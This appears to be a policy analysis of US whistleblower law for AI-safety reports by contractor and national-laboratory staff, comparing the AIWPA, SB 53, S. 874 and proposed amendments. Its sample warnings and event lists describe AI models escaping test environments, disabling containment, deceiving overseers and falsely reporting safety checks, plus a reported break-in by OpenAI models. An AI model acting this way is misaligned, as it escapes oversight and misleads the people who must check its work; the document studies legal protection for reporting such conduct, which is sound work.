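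The security category covers stolen model weights, which the existing danger category probably does not. Its wording also strongly favours employees. A breach that could only "potentially" happen was not enough for Dean Dennis, but under the AIWPA, an employee who described a similar weakness in the storage of a leading model's weights would need only a reasonable belief that it "could potentially allow" theft. She would not have to show that anyone was trying to steal them. The same weakness in the storage of an outdated model's weights would not count.

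The AIWPA has no category for gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority. The bill would protect a contractor's employee who had the VA fellow's evidence about slow benefit claims only if she connected it to a violation of federal law or a danger. She could still report the mismanagement under Section 4712, which the bill does not amend.

An employer might also dispute whether a tool counts as AI. The bill defines AI partly in terms of an "artificial system", and excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors. But the definition also includes any "set of techniques, including machine learning", designed to approximate a cognitive task, and the exclusion does not apply to that part. An employee could rely on that part if their company said its document-sorting tool was just office software.

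### What does "failure to appropriately respond" add?

An employee can report a substantial and specific danger under Section 4712, but under the AIWPA she would have to report that someone failed to respond appropriately to such a danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the failure-to-respond wording, which they describe as unprecedented in federal whistleblower law.

They have three objections. The employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. Nobody knows what "appropriately" means, and courts could take years to decide. An employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and say that the law no longer protected the employee.

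The best reply is that the bill also protects information about "conduct that the covered individual reasonably believes constitutes" an AI violation. An employee would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate, only that someone who knew what she knew could reasonably think so. Suppose a model gives accurate help with a pathogen, and managers install a filter that stops 40 of 100 dangerous requests in testing. They have responded, but an employee who has seen that result could easily believe the response was not appropriate.

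Tribunals already consider an employer's response, as the judge did in Curtis Hall's case about the algae. If the employer's precautions make harm unlikely, an employee will probably lose under either wording. If they don't, she can usually show both a danger and a poor response.

The added words would therefore change fewer cases than Gitau and colleagues suggest, but they could matter a great deal in two situations.

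The AIWPA's wording may not cover the first report of a danger. Suppose a tester discovers that a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen and tells her manager, who fires her the same day. Under Section 4712's wording, she has reported a danger. Under the AIWPA's wording, nobody had yet failed to respond to the danger when she reported it, because nobody else knew about it. She could argue that the developers should have expected the problem and had already failed to prevent it. That argument would work if last year's model did the same thing, but not if the discovery was a real surprise.

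Dismissing her may itself be a poor response to the danger, but the dismissal came after her report, so it is hard to see how the report could have been about it. She could safely complain about the dismissal in a second report, but she would already have lost her job over the first.

Suppose managers restrict the same model to 50 vetted users while engineers spend six weeks building a filter. In the third week, before the filter is finished, the tester tells a member of Congress that the model is still dangerous. She may be right, and the managers' plan may also be reasonable. Section 4712 could protect her report, but the AIWPA might not.

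A defender of the bill could coherently argue that this second result is deliberate, because the law should protect reports of misconduct and these managers have done nothing wrong. But that argument does not justify the first result, which would leave an employee unprotected for giving managers their earliest chance to respond. Gitau and colleagues are therefore right to want the words removed, although they overstate how much an employee would have to prove.

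They also suggest that the wording may have been "a benign drafting choice", but a court would find it difficult to ignore the wording for that reason. Senator Chris Coons, one of the bill's main sponsors, described the failure to respond as part of what an employee would report. His office's *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) says that the bill covers disclosures of "failures to respond to substantial dangers".

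### Would the AIWPA cover laboratory staff?

The bill would apply in most cases because it defines an employer as any person engaged in commerce, or in an industry affecting commerce, who pays someone for work. The definition explicitly includes contractors and subcontractors. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Coverage does not depend on the employer holding a federal contract, so the bill would also protect an engineer whose company has signed only a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department.

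The bill might not protect staff at laboratories run by state universities, such as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, run by the University of California, and Ames National Laboratory, run by Iowa State University. Courts usually presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include a state, and the bill does not say otherwise, so those universities could argue that they are not employers under the bill.

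Unlike Section 4712, the AIWPA has no exclusion for intelligence work. But it protects only a "lawful act", so it would not cover a contractor's employee who gave classified transcripts to someone without clearance. The bill could help a laboratory employee who reports a danger on an intelligence project through a secure channel, if the person receiving the report is on the bill's list of permitted recipients.

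That list includes regulatory officials and agencies, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. Unlike Section 4712, it does not name inspectors general or the officials who oversee contracts. An inspector general with law enforcement powers would probably qualify, but an official who only manages a laboratory's contract might not. The press and outside evaluators are not on the list.

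The employee may report inside the company to a supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes can investigate, stop or "take any other action to address the misconduct". The quoted phrase could cover an engineer who repairs the model, so a report in a bug tracker has a better chance of qualifying than it would under Section 4712.

Outside testers are in a weaker position. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluation organisations often test a company's model under an unpaid partnership. The bill would stop such an organisation from punishing its own researcher, but it would not stop the AI company from demanding that she leave the project, because the company does not pay her. A national laboratory employee who tests a company's model under a memorandum could have the same problem. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement,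 and extending the ban on retaliation to any organisation whose contract lets it influence that person's work.

The bill also gives employees no right to refuse unlawful or dangerous work. If managers ordered a technician to run an unsafe AI-written procedure, the technician would still have to rely on Part 708 for the right to refuse.

An employee with a claim would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. No employment contract could force her into arbitration first. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay, and compensation.

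She would probably have to complain to the Secretary within 90 days, because these complaints follow the procedures of an aviation-safety law that sets that deadline. The bill appears to give her at least six years to sue, but she cannot sue without first making that complaint. A laboratory employee who complains to the Secretary first could be barred from filing a complaint under Part 708.

Neither version of the bill has got far. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows the Senate bill still in the health and labour committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the health and labour committee's chairman in support of the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Representative Obernolte sponsored, went to the Committee on Education and Workforce.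 Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they pass first.

### The amendment to the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill almost every year, so senators often try to attach other proposals to it. Grassley and Coons tried this on 24 June 2026 with amendment 6115 to the 2027 bill. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as "nearly identical" to the AIWPA's, and think the amendment gives the proposal its best chance of a vote.

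The Senate ordered Amendment 6115, one of 541 submitted that day, "to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), which means it is available for a later vote but is not part of the bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Lawmakers were still arguing about the defence bill's contents in early December. Employees can rely on the amendment only if the final act includes its text.

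If the amendment passed, it should cover Energy Department contractors for the same reasons as the AIWPA. Its place in a defence bill would not by itself limit it to defence work. Sayidali and colleagues say that the amendment improves on the AIWPA by adding contractors, but the AIWPA already covers independent contractors and the staff of contracting companies. For laboratory employees, it would probably make little difference which text passed.

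A separate bill, S. 874, doesn't mention AI but aims to protect whistleblowers, including contractor employees, when a federal employee orders the reprisal. Senator Peters brought it to the Senate floor on 29 April 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). It could matter to a laboratory tester if the department objects to her warning more than her own managers do.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of a much larger AI bill in June 2026. The whistleblower part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies most of the AIWPA's procedure but narrows what an employee may report. An "AI violation" would include only violations of federal law or related rules. It would no longer include failures to respond to a danger or AI security vulnerabilities, which the AIWPA covers.

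The same sentence also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct under paragraphs (8) and (9)" of the WPA's main section, so its coverage is closer to the AIWPA's than it first appears. Paragraph (8) contains the WPA's categories of disclosure, and paragraph (9) includes the right to refuse unlawful orders.

If those words give private employees the WPA's categories, the draft could protect some reports that the AIWPA does not. The tester who discovered the dangerous model could report it before anyone had responded badly, and an employee could report managers who keep a failing AI tool in service. But employees would lose the AIWPA's protection for reports about national security and stolen models, unless the facts also fit one of the WPA's categories.

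An employer has two good arguments against this reading. First, paragraph (8) describes disclosures by federal employees and applicants, so a private engineer's report is arguably not a disclosure "under" it. Second, the draft defines employers to include almost every private business, so the broad reading would make a section about AI whistleblowers protect even a bakery's accountant who reports gross mismanagement. Courts doubt that Congress makes such large changes in a passing reference.

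The employee can answer that the reference would add almost nothing if it covered only federal employees, whom the WPA already protects. A court might compromise by applying the WPA's categories only to reports about AI. The sponsors could settle the question by listing the categories they want to protect.

The draft uses almost the same employer definition as the AIWPA, so it would cover most laboratory contractors. It would also create new federal duties, and employees could report violations of them. For example, a large developer would need regular independent audits and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a material misrepresentation in the report it must file after an audit. The audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, but the whistleblower section has no expiry date.

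For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the block would cover the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It might block SB 53's whistleblower clause along with the rest of the statute, at least for models that a developer has not yet deployed. New York's Section 740 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act should still apply because the draft preserves laws of general applicability.

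In June the text was still a draft without a bill number, so it was further from becoming law than the AIWPA, which has reached a committee.

### The six warnings under SB 53 and the AIWPA

The table assumes that each employee tells a permitted recipient and has a reasonable belief. For SB 53, it also assumes that she assesses risks for a frontier developer. For the AIWPA, it assumes that Congress passes the bill as Grassley introduced it.

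| Sample warning | SB 53 | AIWPA |
|---|---|---|
| A model escaped its test environment | Only if the escape shows a risk of catastrophe, or the developer broke SB 53. A break-in that exposes a little private data is probably not enough. | Possibly, if the escape endangers people or national security and managers have not closed the gap. Also if the escape shows that someone could steal the model. |
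| A model helps with a biological weapon, and safeguards are missing | Probably yes. Expert-level help with such a weapon is on the law's list, and an attack could kill more than 50 people. | Probably yes if managers know and have not acted. Doubtful if this is the first anyone has heard of it. |
| The next model will probably deceive its overseers | Probably no. The danger is not specific. | Probably no, for the same reason. It is also unclear what anyone has failed to do. |
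| A contractor misreported safety tests to an agency | Yes if the false results concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's framework. Otherwise probably no. | Yes, if the facts suggest a violation of federal law on false statements or false claims. |
| An agency is using a model for unlawful surveillance | No. Surveillance is not a catastrophic risk under the law. | Yes, if she can identify a violation of federal law. No contract link is necessary. |
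| Managers are keeping a failing AI tool in service | Usually no, unless the failure creates a catastrophic risk or breaks SB 53. | Only if the failure breaks federal law or creates a serious danger. Gross mismanagement alone is not enough. |

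## Should Congress or the Energy Department add explicit AI-safety categories?

The AIWPA would create a separate law for AI workers and leave Section 4712 and Part 708 unchanged. Congress and the department could instead add AI to the contractor laws. Most advocates of explicit AI protection have focused on private companies, whose employees may have no federal protection. Some of their arguments are weaker for contractor employees, who are already protected when they report a substantial and specific danger.

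### The arguments for explicit categories

The best-known argument is that many serious AI risks are still lawful. It comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by AI company insiders (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six of the thirteen signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The letter asked companies for promises and did not propose a statute. Companies would promise to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff raise concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets. The boldest request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

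Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain why the law lags behind technology. When Napster launched in 1999, nobody was sure whether its file-sharing was legal. By the time courts ruled, new services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle whether those services were legal until 2005. Bullock and Arnold imagine an AI company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds weak safeguards, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model. They think it is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, and doubt that an employee fired for telling the government would have any remedy.

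Section 4712 would protect her if that company held a federal contract. It does not require her to find an illegal act, and an attack that cripples a hospital or a water supply endangers public health. For contractors, the argument that some AI risks are lawful therefore supports a narrower change, covering harms outside "health or safety", such as the theft of model weights, and dangers that a judge might think too improbable to qualify.

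A second difficulty is that employees have to decide whether to speak before any judge has ruled. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, thinks uncertainty about what the law permits may still deter many people. LawAI adds that even someone whom existing law covers might be more willing to come forward after reading about a clear new statute. One of the AIWPA's sponsors wanted to make the protections "crystal clear", according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025). Nondisclosure agreements provide some evidence that uncertainty deters reporting. A March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, cited by Sayidali and colleagues, found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know that.

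New wording can also create uncertainty. Tribunals have spent decades interpreting "substantial and specific danger", but none has decided what an "AI security vulnerability" is. A new clause makes the law more predictable only if it is more concrete than the phrase it supplements.

Supporters also argue that insiders know things regulators can't easily find out. Coons said he had long worried that companies know much more about their products' risks than regulators, researchers and the public do. Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits expose 16.5%. Bullock and Arnold point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, in an industry the government already regulates heavily.

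These figures show that insiders are valuable, but not that the present categories keep AI insiders quiet. The figures concern fraud and securities offences, and a contractor's employee can already report fraud. The commission also pays for tips, which neither contractor law does. The evidence from METR is more relevant. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about automated research, so an outsider could not have raised a concern based on the redacted material.

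Congress has protected whistleblowers in particular industries before. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* compares AI with earlier "powerful developing sectors" whose insiders had no explicit protection until Congress acted. An article in the National Law Review lists nuclear energy in 1978 and airlines in 2000 among the precedents.

The nuclear and airline laws are imperfect models because they mainly protect people who report breaches of detailed safety rules, and AI has few such rules. The railway law is a better model because, as Bullock and Arnold note, it also protects workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions", which need not break any rule. But Section 4712 already gives contractor employees similar protection, so these precedents support a special AI law for private companies more strongly than a new category for contractors.

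### Objections and replies

Contractors' employees may not need a new AI-safety category because their existing protections already use the "substantial and specific" test. Among supporters of AI legislation, LawAI suggests using the same test in AI laws, and Sayidali and colleagues praise it as familiar and reasonably broad.

But the phrase does not cover all AI-safety warnings equally. The warning about a biological weapon has a better chance under it in federal court than at OHA. The phrase may exclude a warning about an escape that nobody can yet connect to an injury, and it does not clearly cover a warning about stolen weights.

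Lists of AI dangers also go out of date. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill that had not yet become law. By late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language about containing AI to the bill, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

Lists can miss foreseeable harms too. LawAI described a hypothetical model that gives excellent advice on conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. An early version of SB 53 would not have covered it because explosives were not among the bill's four routes to catastrophe. Gantt gives the example of chatbots that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. Ganz and Koch therefore recommend protecting reports of danger regardless of how the harm occurs. Congress should not replace the general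 category with a list, but drafters can meet much of this objection by including both and letting an agency add to the list.

But even an additional category could narrow the existing one by implication. If Congress added "dangers from artificial intelligence" to Section 4712, an employer could argue that the previous wording must have excluded them, since otherwise the addition would have been pointless. This argument could be most harmful under laws that Congress had not amended. For example, a clause meant to help contractors could make it harder for a civil servant to win a claim under the WPA.

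Congress can prevent this by writing "including" before the new words, or by stating that they do not narrow any other protection. SB 53 has such a provision, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds its meaning unclear. An Energy Department case also suggests that specific protections need not narrow general ones. Nuclear workers have had their own statute since 1978, yet when Curtis Hall warned about radioactive capsules, the judge considered his warnings under Part 708's general danger category. The judge rejected them, but not because nuclear dangers belonged under another law.

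Critics' most specific objection is vagueness. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* quotes a reply in which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the policy requested in the Right to Warn letter "arbitrarily broad and underdefined". He accepted that fields that manage serious risks usually develop some whistleblower protection, but thought this policy would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary.

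The law firm Wiley has raised a similar objection to a proposal for the 2027 defence bill, which a House subcommittee released in May 2026. The proposal would have contractors' staff report AI incidents to the Pentagon through a process for protected disclosures. An incident would include any event in which an AI system could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved guardrails or materially declines in performance. Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and predicts that contractors may hesitate to show the government unfinished models.

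Wiley advises government contractors, but its concern is reasonable. Almost every model under development gets worse at something after an update. If every report of such a decline counted as a protected disclosure, an engineer who lost an ordinary argument about a release could present her dismissal as retaliation. Requiring the harm to be substantial and specific would exclude most of these cases. Contractors already face the risk Wiley describes, since their employees can report dangerous unfinished models under existing law.

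The draft's protection is weak. It would protect someone who reports in good faith from "adverse contract action" taken "on the basis of that report alone", which does not clearly cover dismissal by a private employer. The test would also be much harder to meet than the one in Section 4712, which requires only that the report contributed to the dismissal.

### Can a wider category keep secrets safe?

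Achiam also objected that confidential information from AI companies can be "outright dangerous" in the wrong hands. He said companies had tolerated a lot of public worrying by their staff on the understanding that nobody shared confidential information, and he feared the letter would damage that trust. Mowshowitz was sympathetic to the letter but thought its request on confidential disclosures was "asking a lot".

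LawAI describes two ways an overly broad law could do harm. A company could hire a competitor's employee and call the secrets she brought with her a disclosure. Someone who published evidence of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

Both objections are stronger against protecting public disclosure than against adding a category to the contractor laws. A new category would expand what employees may report without necessarily changing who may receive the report, and neither Section 4712 nor Part 708 lists competitors or the press as recipients. Advocates disagree about whether to protect public disclosures. In July 2026, Ganz and Koch advised against doing so in the United States because they regard such protection as unprecedented. That same month, Gitau and colleagues, including both Ganz and Koch, recommended protecting public disclosures of unclassified information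 if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent.

A dedicated office could make confidential reports safer. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) recommend a government office or hotline, partly because companies could trust it to protect their secrets. Ganz and Koch add that an agency receiving reports needs technical experts to assess them. Many such experts work at the Energy Department's laboratories, though an investigator would have to choose ones who don't work for the contractor under investigation.

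A new danger category would not by itself give employees immunity for disclosing trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person who gives a trade secret to the government in confidence is immune from civil and criminal liability, but LawAI explains that this applies only if she does so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who gives an inspector general secret test results about a *lawful* danger may therefore be protected against dismissal but have no immunity under that Act if the company sues her. She could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation. Congress could more simply extend the immunity to confidential reports of danger, which might help AI employees more than any change to the categories.

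### Four ways to change contractor law

#### Add national security to the danger category

A drafter could borrow the AIWPA's three kinds of danger without its requirement that somebody failed to respond. The category in Section 4712 would become:

> "a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, including a danger arising from the development, testing or use of artificial intelligence"

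Part 708 would also keep its reference to employees. The word "including" would make it hard for an employer to argue that the older words exclude AI.

The sample clause would most clearly help someone who reports that a foreign government could steal a model's weights. By his own account, which Mowshowitz summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo at OpenAI about protecting model weights and research secrets from espionage, and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says the company later told him the memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. Its official reason was that he had leaked information. A contractor's employee who wrote a similar memo today would struggle to show a danger to health or safety. Under the sample clause, she would need to show only that the theft was a specific and likely danger to national security.

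Among the six sample warnings, this clause would mainly help the employee whose model escaped, and only if the model reached something like a defence network. She would no longer have to connect the escape to an injury. The clause would give the employee who reports help with a biological weapon a second argument, but she would still have to show that the harm was likely. The prediction about a deceptive successor would remain too vague. The clause would not affect the reports of false test results or unlawful surveillance, and it would help with the failing tool only if the tool protected something important to national security.

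The risk is that people can describe almost any AI policy as a matter of national security. One engineer could say that releasing a model early helps a foreign rival copy it, and another could say that six more weeks of safety tests will let the rival catch up. Congress could reduce this problem by adding the Whistleblower Protection Act's exclusion for communications about lawful policy decisions.

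#### Add a defined list of AI events

A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand already contains something like a list of AI-safety categories, though for company reporting rather than whistleblower protection. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. They would also have to disclose past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions.

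A whistleblower clause could use a shorter list:

> "information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence that an artificial intelligence system that the employer develops, tests or uses:
>
> (i) gained access to a computer system without authorisation, or disabled a control meant to contain it;
>
> (ii) gave substantial help with a weapon capable of mass casualties, while safeguards against such help were missing or had failed;
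>
> (iii) gave the people overseeing it false information about a safety check; or
>
> (iv) was copied or taken without authorisation.
>
> The agency may add events by regulation. This list does not limit any other category."

This clause would protect the warnings about the escaped model and the biological weapon without any argument about how likely injury was. It would not protect a researcher who only predicts that the next model will deceive people, because she would not be reporting an event. But it would protect her rewritten report about the robot arm, which describes the model falsely claiming to have checked that nobody was within reach. She would no longer have to persuade a court under Section 4712 that laboratory technicians count as members of the public. The clause would add no protection for the three warnings about human wrongdoing.

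The list would also cover much normal work. Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards in a secure setting to find out what it can do. The second item would cover a report of any such test that produced dangerous answers, even if everyone had followed the plan. A drafter could fix this by requiring that people outside the test had access to the model. The third item is harder to fix. If a contractor runs 10,000 automated tasks a week and the model falsely reports a safety check in 0.5% of them, that makes 50 qualifying events a week, most of which may be harmless. Limiting the item to checks that protect people from serious injury would exclude many of these events, but it would bring back part of the argument about danger that the list was meant to avoid.

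The Banks-Gillibrand approach might achieve much of the same result without Congress changing whistleblower law. Once a regulation requires companies to report stolen weights within 72 hours, a company that hides a theft violates it, and an employee can report that violation. But the employee would not be protected if the company reported the theft on time and then dismissed her for having raised it first, unless her report also fitted another category.

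#### Protect reports of departures from a safety framework

Congress could instead protect an employee who reports a material departure from her employer's published safety framework. She could compare the company's promises with its conduct, and a judge would not have to predict a catastrophe. If the framework promised to contain models during testing, or to stop them from helping with biological weapons, a report that managers had knowingly failed to do so would qualify. Disclosing that the company had made a false report to the agency might also qualify if the framework promised accurate results.

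The protection would depend on what the company had chosen to promise, so a careful company with a detailed framework would be more exposed than a careless one with a vague framework, and a company with no framework would not be exposed at all. This is a serious weakness at the national laboratories, where a contractor that only uses or adapts another company's model may have no framework of its own. The department could require one in its operating contracts, but breaching it would then already come close to violating a rule.

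The Great American AI Act would make a separate framework clause less necessary for the largest developers. The Act would require them to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Departing from a plan would then violate federal law. The clause would mostly help employees of smaller developers that had published a framework voluntarily, and those companies could respond by withdrawing it.

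#### Leave the text alone and issue guidance

OHA and the inspectors general could publish worked examples of AI reports that the existing categories cover. In one, they might explain that a model with access to hospital equipment can pose a danger even if it has not yet hurt anyone. In another, they might explain that a judge should consider the chance that a fault causes harm before anyone fixes it, not just the chance that it does so in a single run. Part 708 already requires employers to post a notice about the programme, and that notice could link to the examples.

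Guidance is quick and would make the law easier to understand, but it can't add national security to a phrase about health and safety, and it would not bind a federal court. An employee could rely on an encouraging example, lose her job and then find that the judge disagreed with it. The examples would therefore need a plain statement of which points remain unsettled.

| Change | Warnings it would newly help | What it might wrongly include | Who could make it |
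|---|---|---|---|
| Add national security | Stolen weights; an escape into a sensitive system | Disputes over export policy or competition with rivals | Congress for Section 4712; the department for Part 708 |
| Add a list of events | The escaped model; help with a biological weapon; the rewritten warning about the robot arm | Planned tests and harmless faults | Congress for Section 4712; the department for Part 708 |
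| Protect reports of departures from a framework | An escape or missing safeguards, if the framework covers them | Minor promises, unless the departure must be material | Congress for Section 4712; the department for Part 708 |
| Issue guidance | None outright, but it could strengthen borderline reports of danger | Little | OHA and inspectors general |

Adding national security is probably the best change to the statute. It fills a gap that interpretation can't easily close, and it keeps the "substantial and specific" test, which excludes most ordinary disagreements. A list would help more of the sample warnings qualify, but its drafters would have to predict which kinds of events will matter. The list would fit better in regulations that require companies to report incidents, because an agency can revise those after an event no one predicted. Guidance is worth issuing whether or not Congress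 changes the statute.

### What could the Energy Department do without Congress?

The Energy Department issued Part 708 as a regulation and can amend it by issuing another. It proposed its last revision on 30 April 2019, received one public comment and put the new rule into force on 1 October. Those changes were mainly procedural, so although they show how quickly the department can act, they don't establish how much it has the power to change.

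The history of the categories is better evidence of the Department of Energy's power to change them. The 1992 rule had looser standards for violations and mismanagement than the present one. The department describes the 2019 revision as the first since 1999, so it almost certainly narrowed the categories in 1999. If it could narrow them by regulation, it should generally be able to widen them the same way.

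The 2019 rule relies on the Atomic Energy Act and on the laws that created the department and let it manage its work. These laws are a good basis for a category about AI at a department-owned laboratory run by a contractor. The category should also be able to cover national security, because the department maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A contractor could still challenge the new rule in court, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The department would be safest if it limited the category to work under its own contracts.

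An amended Part 708 would still leave gaps. The department could not give employees a jury trial, grant immunity under trade secrets law or change the categories in Section 4712. It also could not add danger as a category in the separate programme for classified disclosures, because Congress set that programme's categories by statute. The department could later remove any AI category it had added, and its pending proposal to let all of Part 708 expire would do so.

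Congress already has a suitable bill for amending Section 4712. The Senate passed S. 874, the U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), on 29 April 2026. It would rewrite the list of protected disclosures but keep the words "public health or safety", so adding national security would take only a few more words. The bill would also make three changes that could help AI employees:

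- It puts danger in a separate clause from the categories that require a link to a federal contract. This would strengthen the argument that danger needs no such link.
- It protects people who refuse an order that would make them violate a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant. Section 4712 has no right of refusal at present.
- It deletes the exclusion for intelligence work, although it gives nobody a new right to disclose classified information.

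Like the AIWPA, S. 874 would lapse when the present Congress ends. The annual defence bill is another possible route, since an earlier one created Section 4712, but the 2027 bill has been contentious. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, and a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government.

### Outside evaluators

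A new AI-safety category would help only people the law covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often use contractors for safety work such as red-teaming. But Section 4712 does not protect an evaluator's staff if the evaluator tests a model without pay.

Gitau and colleagues cite Section 4712 as a precedent for covering these people, because it protects staff who do not work directly for the government. They also cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that law, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

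These precedents support extending protection beyond a single employer, but they all involve people who are paid. An unpaid evaluator needs a different remedy as well as a wider definition, because she has no lost wages for double back pay to replace. Companies usually punish an evaluator by cutting off her access to the model. Sayidali and colleagues accept that violating a company's terms of service can be a fair reason to cut off access, but worry that the company can use the same terms against someone who has found something inconvenient. A useful law would let a judge restore her access, or at least let her keep and hand over the evidence she had already collected.

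S. 874 would protect contractors and subcontractors as well as their staff. An evaluation organisation with a federal subcontract could then complain on its own behalf if a larger contractor dropped it for reporting a danger. An unpaid partner would still have no claim. The Energy Department could help unpaid partners at its own sites by forbidding laboratory contractors to punish them for reporting a danger. It could not impose the same rule on an AI company that has only signed a memorandum of understanding unless the company agreed.

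### Reports that are part of the job

Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reports that employees make as part of their normal duties, without any extra burden of proof. Neither contractor law excludes such reports now, so for contractors the change would mostly prevent an argument that employers might otherwise try. One sentence would be enough:

> "A disclosure is not excluded because the employee made it in the normal course of her duties."

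This sentence would be fairly harmless alongside the present categories, because most routine test reports do not describe a substantial and specific danger. It could have a much larger effect alongside a list of AI events, because a red-teamer who does her job well might record a listed event every week.

Gitau and colleagues also propose that the law should presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. A red-teamer who filed a qualifying report every week would always be within that period, so the law would presume that any dismissal was retaliation. The employer could rebut the presumption, but would have to do so even if she had stopped coming to work. If Congress wants to adopt the presumption and also protect reports that employees make as part of their jobs, it should keep any list of qualifying AI events short, or start the 90 days only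 when an employee reports to someone outside her normal reporting line.
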